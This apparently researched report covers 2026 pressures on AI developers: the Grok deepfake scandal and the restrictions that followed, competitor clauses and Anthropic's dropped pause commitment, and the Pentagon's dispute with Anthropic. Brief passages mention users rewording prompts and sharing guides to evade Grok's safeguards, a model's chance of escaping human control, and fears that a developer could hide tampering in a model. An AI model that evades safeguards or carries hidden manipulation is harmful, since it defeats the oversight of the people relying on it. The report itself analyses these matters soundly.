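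The restriction of 9 January stopped users who didn't pay from getting image replies from Grok's account on X, but they could still use X's "Edit image" button or the separate Grok app and website. According to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*, Downing Street said X had merely turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", and that the change proved X could act quickly when it wanted to.

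The country blocks can't have caused this first restriction, because Indonesia blocked Grok a day later. Ofcom's demand is a more plausible cause. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* confirms that the deadline for X's explanation was also 9 January. But India had also ordered X that week to stop Grok from generating obscene content, and the European Commission had told the company to keep all its documents about Grok (Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery* lists both orders). There is moderate evidence that the outcry and the official demands together caused the change, but only weak evidence that any one of them did.

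Eight months of occasional press reports had much less effect. xAI even expanded Grok's image editing during that time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the public was also far angrier in January than in the previous May.

### Which pressure caused the wider restriction

On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Later that day X announced the wider restriction on editing photos of real people. The restriction covered what users could do with Grok on X and was unrelated to the thresholds in xAI's safety framework.

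Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok on the Saturday and Sunday, three to four days before the announcement (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Ofcom was also threatening X with penalties. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

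xAI also blocked image generation in certain countries only. This suggests that it was worried about particular governments' laws. A company that had simply decided the images were wrong would have had no obvious reason to stop making them in some places and not others. There is therefore moderate evidence that government pressure caused the January restrictions, but the blocks, the British investigation and California's inquiry arrived too close together to separate. Neither X nor xAI said which of them mattered. The private lawsuits came too late to have had any effect on the announcement, since the first, by the mother of one of Musk's children, was filed on 15 January.

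Apple also pressed xAI to change Grok. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and Apple replied in a letter dated 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected xAI's first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After another round, it accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok.

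This is strong evidence that Apple got xAI to make at least the last of those changes to the Grok app. Apple had a reason to sound tough, because the senators were accusing it of doing nothing, but its account is specific and it wrote the letter within weeks of the events. The Next Web says Apple's threat explains all the restrictions xAI announced in January. That is harder to accept without knowing when Apple sent each rejection, because some of the public restrictions may have come first.

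Apple's threat and the country blocks both used loss of market access as pressure. Indonesia could block Grok only for people in Indonesia, whereas Apple could withhold it from new users on iPhones in many countries at once. Apple also inspected each new version before approving it, while a government that blocks a chatbot usually has to rely on the company's description of its fixes.

### What the blocking countries obtained

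Of the countries that blocked Grok, the Philippines is the most likely to have won a concession beyond X's wider restriction. It blocked Grok two days after X announced that restriction, so X can't have made the announcement to get the block lifted. The Philippines restored access five days later, after xAI committed to removing specific tools to address concerns about child safety. This sequence makes it likely that the block led to the commitment, and the evidence is moderate. It is less clear whether xAI removed those tools only in the Philippines.

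Malaysia blocked Grok for 12 days and restored access after X said it had added safety measures. These may have been the measures X had already announced worldwide. If so, Malaysia helped bring about that change, but X did nothing further for Malaysia specifically. Indonesia kept its block for about three weeks. All three countries lifted their blocks without waiting for independent tests to show that Grok had stopped making the images.

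### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions only partly worked. CBS News reported on 26 January that X and the Grok app still let users digitally undress people, and NBC News later found that users could get round some of the restrictions by rewording their requests.

Fontana and colleagues ran the most systematic test. Between 19 February and 27 March, they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies on X at random times, collecting about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in roughly 50,000 of them. An AI model checked whether each user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had produced one, and human reviewers corrected the model's errors. Fontana and colleagues estimated that Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person in about 3% of the image conversations, or 1,500.

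This was more than a month after X promised to stop, and the images kept appearing throughout the period. About 42% of the abusive requests involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Four-fifths of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The study can't show how much the restrictions helped, because nobody had taken a comparable sample before January. It also covers only public replies on X, not what people made privately in the Grok app.

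In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that people were openly sharing guides to evading the restrictions. xAI told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits" users from making explicit deepfakes without consent or undressing real people with its tools. That is a rule for users, and it gives little information about how well xAI's software enforces it.

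The weakness of the safeguards is less surprising given the size of Grok's safety team. It had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle.

### Investigations without fines

The threatened fines have been slow to come. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only X under investigation. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, and it had still made no finding against X. During the investigation, Ofcom told X that some accounts without age checks could see pornography. X fixed the problem immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case.

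The European Commission was investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by 3 December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. The Commission had fined X €120 million about a month before the January outcry, so that fine was not a penalty for the images. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes* notes that the US government responded to the fine by imposing a travel ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the law. Another large fine could therefore lead to further US retaliation.

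Courts and other regulators have gone a little further. In March a Dutch court ruled that Grok must be disabled in the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026), and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. SpaceX, now Grok's parent company, estimated the legal risks linked to the chatbot at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, though the largest regulators have not yet imposed a fine.

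### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes had been on sale for years before Grok's users made them a political issue. On 15 January, the day after X's announcement, 57 members of the European Parliament cited the backlash against Grok and called for a ban under the AI Act (MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). In March the Parliament backed a ban by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*). Negotiators agreed on the text in early May, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Dutch News also traces the amendment to Grok, so there is fairly strong evidence that this incident led to the ban.

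The EU ban covers much more than Grok. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell AI systems in the EU for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, or sell systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use. The second rule applies to any developer whose model can make images, including companies that had no part in the scandal. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and software that detects abuse among the acceptable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

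Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. She is right that passing a new law can take the place of enforcing an old one. But the ban also covers small apps and the companies that build the models, while the Act's duty to assess risks applies to very large platforms.

Enforcement has started badly. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports research for Green members of the Parliament which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but governments had also not prepared well. A national regulator had earlier told Tech Policy Press, in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement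 remains unclear*, that the EU had not fully settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and its AI Office.

The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading. Pressing the app stores may be quicker than pursuing each developer, given Apple's success with Grok in January, but it won't remove websites.

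## Competitors' moves and the weakening of pause commitments

Governments and Apple pushed xAI to add safeguards to Grok, but competition has more often given companies a reason to weaken theirs. Since 2024, several large developers have reserved the right to relax safeguards in response to rivals' actions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, arguing mainly that it made no sense to pause alone.

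### A safeguard that costs three months

Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally capable models ready for release, and each could spend three months building a safeguard against misuse. If both build it, neither falls behind the other and the world is safer. If only A builds it, A falls three months behind and criminals can use B's model instead. The table shows A's score for each outcome, with 3 as the best.

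| | B builds the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A builds the safeguard | 3 | 0 |
| A skips it | 2 | 1 |

A should build the safeguard if B builds it (3 beats 2) and skip it if B skips it (1 beats 0). B faces the same choice, so both could end up building it or both skipping it, depending on what each expects the other to do. With a pause commitment, A promises to build the safeguard whatever B does, but a competitor clause lets A back out if B skips it.

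These scores assume that A values a safer world more than a three-month lead. If A prefers the lead, the 3 and the 2 swap, and A should skip the safeguard whatever B does. Both kinds of company would find a competitor clause useful, so outsiders can't tell from the clause which kind a company is. In both cases, a regulator could solve the problem by requiring A and B to build the safeguard.

### How competitor clauses spread

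Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a very narrow competitor clause, and the first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the British research nonprofit GovAI, found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks were explicitly or implicitly comparing their own risks with those of competitors' models.

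| Date | Company | What the company allowed itself |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | To loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | To lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | To make its safeguards depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
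| February 2025 | Meta | To treat a model as Critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | To adjust its safeguards if a rival released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | To reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

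Meta's provision can have a similar effect, although it doesn't mention rivals' safeguards. Once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, Meta can argue that its own model is no longer what makes the harm possible, so its promise to stop developing a Critical model would not apply. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies this test in practice.

Three of the five big developers adopted broad versions of these provisions within seven months of Anthropic's October 2024 clause. They may have copied Anthropic or faced the same competition. The evidence for either explanation is weak, and none of the clauses names a rival or event that prompted it.

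### Risk measured relative to competitors

The companies' argument is that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one adds little danger. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but they point out that a company would have to establish three things before relying on it:

1. The rival's model really has passed the threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not determined whether the model needed them.
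2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not add much to the total risk.

The third is doubtful even for deliberate misuse. A terrorist may not know that the rival's model is less protected, may find it harder to use, or may get more help from both models than from either alone. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot worsens some users' mental health, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm more people. And if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

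Williams and colleagues also worry that each company could correctly judge that its own change added little risk, while the changes together added a lot. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They do not show that any company has misused a competitor clause, but their analysis suggests that companies should at least exclude accidents and loss of control from these clauses.

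### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing new ones, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no such general promise. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

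Many of the stronger safeguards for more capable models, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model, are now only recommendations to the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

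In an appendix, Anthropic describes what it will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
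- **All its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In the example above, Anthropic promises to build the safeguard if B does, or if B is far behind. It makes no such promise if B is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful B is. This last case may be the usual one, since Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

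Some of Anthropic's defenders think little has changed, because the old policy already had a competitor clause. Zvi Mowshowitz points out an important difference in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old clause applied only if another developer had already passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic can now pass a threshold first, without the safeguards it recommends to everyone else, unless its lead is large enough for the appendix to apply.

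In early April, revision 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification. Anthropic did delay training its next model in November 2026, so a company may still pause without having promised to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the other changes. Since late April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and veto its choice of reviewers. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it revised its threshold for automated AI research. It also stopped promising to show unredacted risk assessments to every regular employee, though at least 200 must still see them.

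### Anthropic's reasons and what it added

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February rewrite besides the risk of falling behind less careful rivals. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

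Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement some future safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

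Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Ambiguous tests are a good reason for better tests or a wider safety margin, but not for carrying on when a company knows its safeguards are inadequate. The argument that one company can't achieve some safeguards alone is more relevant to dropping the pause, though Anthropic had managed ASL-3 by itself at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic's case for dropping the pause therefore depends mostly on a prediction about rivals and governments.

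Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with three main measures. First, it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Second, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if that explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. Third, a Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to check those records for threats. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

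The third measure is outside review of the Risk Reports, but the February policy required this only when a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund think the reports and the roadmap are valuable, although Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. They came to see the update more favourably because they preferred an honest change to a pause commitment that Anthropic would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

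### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it had made a U-turn.

Critics reply that Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained in 2023 that the company had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted the pause commitment and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions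 were clear, not that Anthropic could never change them.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely accepts the criticism. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. So Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy, but it had benefited from a stronger promise than it was prepared to keep.

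That doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the pause commitment. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, given the company's aims. He objects that Anthropic called it a commitment at all, and that nobody can now hold the company to the new policy. Other critics objected that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as beyond its control, when it could have argued publicly for a coordinated pause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

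### Competition or the Pentagon

Anthropic released the new policy the same day news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing the company to relax its limits on military use. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted the timing. A spokeswoman told Time that the two were unrelated, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), and Duffy and Eadicicco reported the same for CNN.

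Anthropic would probably have denied a connection either way, but other evidence supports its denial. Thomas says staff could read early discussions of a similar policy in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months before publication. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its talks with the Pentagon concerned its Usage Policy, a separate document, and its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic kept those limits, and dropping the pause commitment did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demand.

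The evidence that the Pentagon caused the change is therefore weak. Mowshowitz says the board approved the policy only "very recently", so the Pentagon could have affected the final timing, but nothing public suggests that it did.

There is moderate evidence that competition was one reason Anthropic weakened its pause commitment. Anthropic gave it as the main reason in the policy itself, and Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas also cites competition, but adds that too few other companies had adopted similar policies and that precise thresholds had worked badly. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, so no particular move by a rival triggered the change. Every major developer faces similar competition, so Anthropic can't be compared with one that doesn't.

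### Four companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in six areas covering 37 indicators, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

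| | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework because reviewers valued its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review. The grades measure much more than whether a company kept its commitments, so they are a poor guide to how far each company retreated.

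The finding about pauses also covers different kinds of changes. Anthropic removed its pause commitment. OpenAI's main framework still includes its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, but the company added a competitor clause that could weaken the required safeguards. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also backslid.

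Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These views matter more for the grades than for the changes in wording, which anyone can check. The institute's evidence ends before OpenAI paused some of its training that summer.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had by then endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all of them wanted other leading developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. In the example, each company offered to build the safeguard if the other did, but neither would go first.

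### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In a "race to the top", one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. Anthropic says its 2023 policy worked this way, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind eight.

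The frameworks spread, but METR's proposal and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul had also encouraged companies to publish them, so the timing is weak evidence that rivals published because Anthropic had. The evidence that Anthropic influenced what they wrote is better. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also says that some companies have built filters against biological weapons similar to its own.

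Companies can copy weaker provisions as easily as stronger ones. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their competitor clauses four and six months after Anthropic broadened its own. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the February 2026 rewrite as an excuse to lower their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Meta and Google DeepMind issued new versions of their frameworks that April, but the timing alone can't show that Anthropic influenced them.

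Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that recruitment drives the race to the top, because if researchers choose Anthropic for its safety work, rivals will have to do similar work to attract them. Thomas's admission about recruiting supports the claim that safety work attracts researchers. The claim that rivals will respond by doing similar work is harder to support. When OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024, it did not restore their team or the computing power OpenAI had promised them.

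Much of the difference between what companies copied and what they dropped probably comes from how much each commitment would hurt their business. A company can publish a framework without delaying a product, and a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons affects few customers. A pause could set a company back months relative to its rivals. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its appendix, where it promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if the cost is similar or lower, and even then does not promise to delay a model.

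## Military contracts and the rules on weapons and surveillance

A company that refuses some military work mostly risks losing a customer, whereas one that pauses development risks falling behind its rivals. Google risked losing the Pentagon's business in 2018, when its employees persuaded it to leave a Pentagon programme and promise not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise less than seven years later. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the US government did much more than cancel its contract.

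### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Project Maven used AI to identify vehicles and other objects in footage from military drones. Google joined in 2017, but most of Google's staff found out only in early 2018. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

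There is strong evidence that the staff caused both decisions. Leaked emails showed that Google executives had expected Maven to grow into a much larger business, so they had not been planning to leave the project. The employees had asked Google never to build technology for war, but the principles still allowed other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity and training.

### How OpenAI and Google loosened their rules

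OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase without announcing it, a change noticed by The Intercept, an investigative news site. The policy still banned using its models to develop weapons or hurt anyone. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old ban had ruled out national security work it approved of, such as a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency. No particular trigger is known, and the evidence for OpenAI's explanation is weak because it comes from the company itself.

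Google removed its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer lists applications it will refuse to build.

By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made their models available for US defence or intelligence work. There is moderate evidence that this competition contributed to Google's change, because its rivals had moved first and Google's own explanation is consistent with it. President Trump had also returned to office two weeks before the change, and no internal record shows how much that mattered.

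### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

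In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

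On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Amodei and other Anthropic representatives met him on 24 February, the same day the company published a safety policy that no longer included its pause commitment. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

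Hegseth made two threats that were hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government uses to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic is the first American company to receive it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

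On 2 March, Michael wrote a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Negotiations still continued, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March. A federal court in California heard the first, about a procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary". The second, about a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

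| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the second designation while the case continues |
| 27 August | California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently blocks the measures |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

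In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole justification was the four-page memo Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what the Pentagon typed into it. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

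The government's lawyers then changed their argument, saying the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude before delivering it. Lawfare describes this as a worry about undisclosed guardrails in the company's products. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left the government's distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

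Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges gave that distrust much more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

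The tampering the majority fears is technically possible, since testing can't reliably reveal everything a developer has trained a model to do. But any developer could tamper with its models, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had considered it. Anthropic had also announced its restrictions openly and put them in a contract, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. The government's appeal against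 the March injunction in California was also still pending in October.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The California judgment prevents the Pentagon from cutting off contractors' other business with Anthropic, and stops the rest of the government from enforcing Trump's order. Even so, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in April, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

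The Pentagon had nearly finished switching to other suppliers by September. Michael estimates in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 90% of the classified work had moved. Project Maven's successor, which the software company Palantir runs, had dropped Claude months earlier. Michael said the system's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, though he had a strong motive to say so.

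### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it included the two principles Anthropic had fought for, but the terms OpenAI published permitted use for all lawful purposes. They restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and that its engineers would stay involved.

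Many users were angry. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT's mobile app roughly quadrupled in a day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused.

On 2 March Altman announced that the contract would be amended to say that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He announced no similar change to the terms on weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the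 agreement a few days later.

There is moderate evidence that the backlash caused the amendment. The amendment came within three days, and Altman's explanation was embarrassing. However, no inside account shows whether he was more worried about users or staff.

People still disagree about how much the amendment binds the Pentagon. Critics point to the word "intentionally", which could allow surveillance of Americans when the target is someone else. The new sentence also begins by referring to existing law, so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids only what was already illegal. OpenAI replies that the contract names specific practices and that its technical controls give it a way to detect violations. Amodei had called such controls "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was a competitor who had just lost the work, and he wrote the memo before the amendment.

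The reference to bought data seems to add some protection, because US agencies have often bought information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Enforcement is weaker, because although OpenAI could object or end the contract if it suspected a breach, it might be reluctant to do so after seeing what had just happened to a supplier that did not accept the Pentagon's terms.

### Why Google's staff won in 2018

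Later staff campaigns achieved much less. In February 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to drop a contract of about $480 million for army headsets, and chief executive Satya Nadella refused. In 2024, Google fired about 50 workers after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The same year, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts, with no visible result. In 2026, OpenAI kept its deal, and its staff at most helped to get one clause rewritten.

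The size of the contracts explains some of this. Maven was worth only several million dollars to Google at the time, far less than Microsoft's headset contract. But Google's executives did give up the much larger business they had expected Maven to lead to.

A rival's willingness to take the work seems to matter less to a company's decision than one might expect. Google could be replaced in 2018 too, since Palantir took over much of its role in Maven, but Google's staff still got the company to withdraw. Rivals do affect what a refusal achieves. Google's withdrawal did not end Maven, and Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from using AI.

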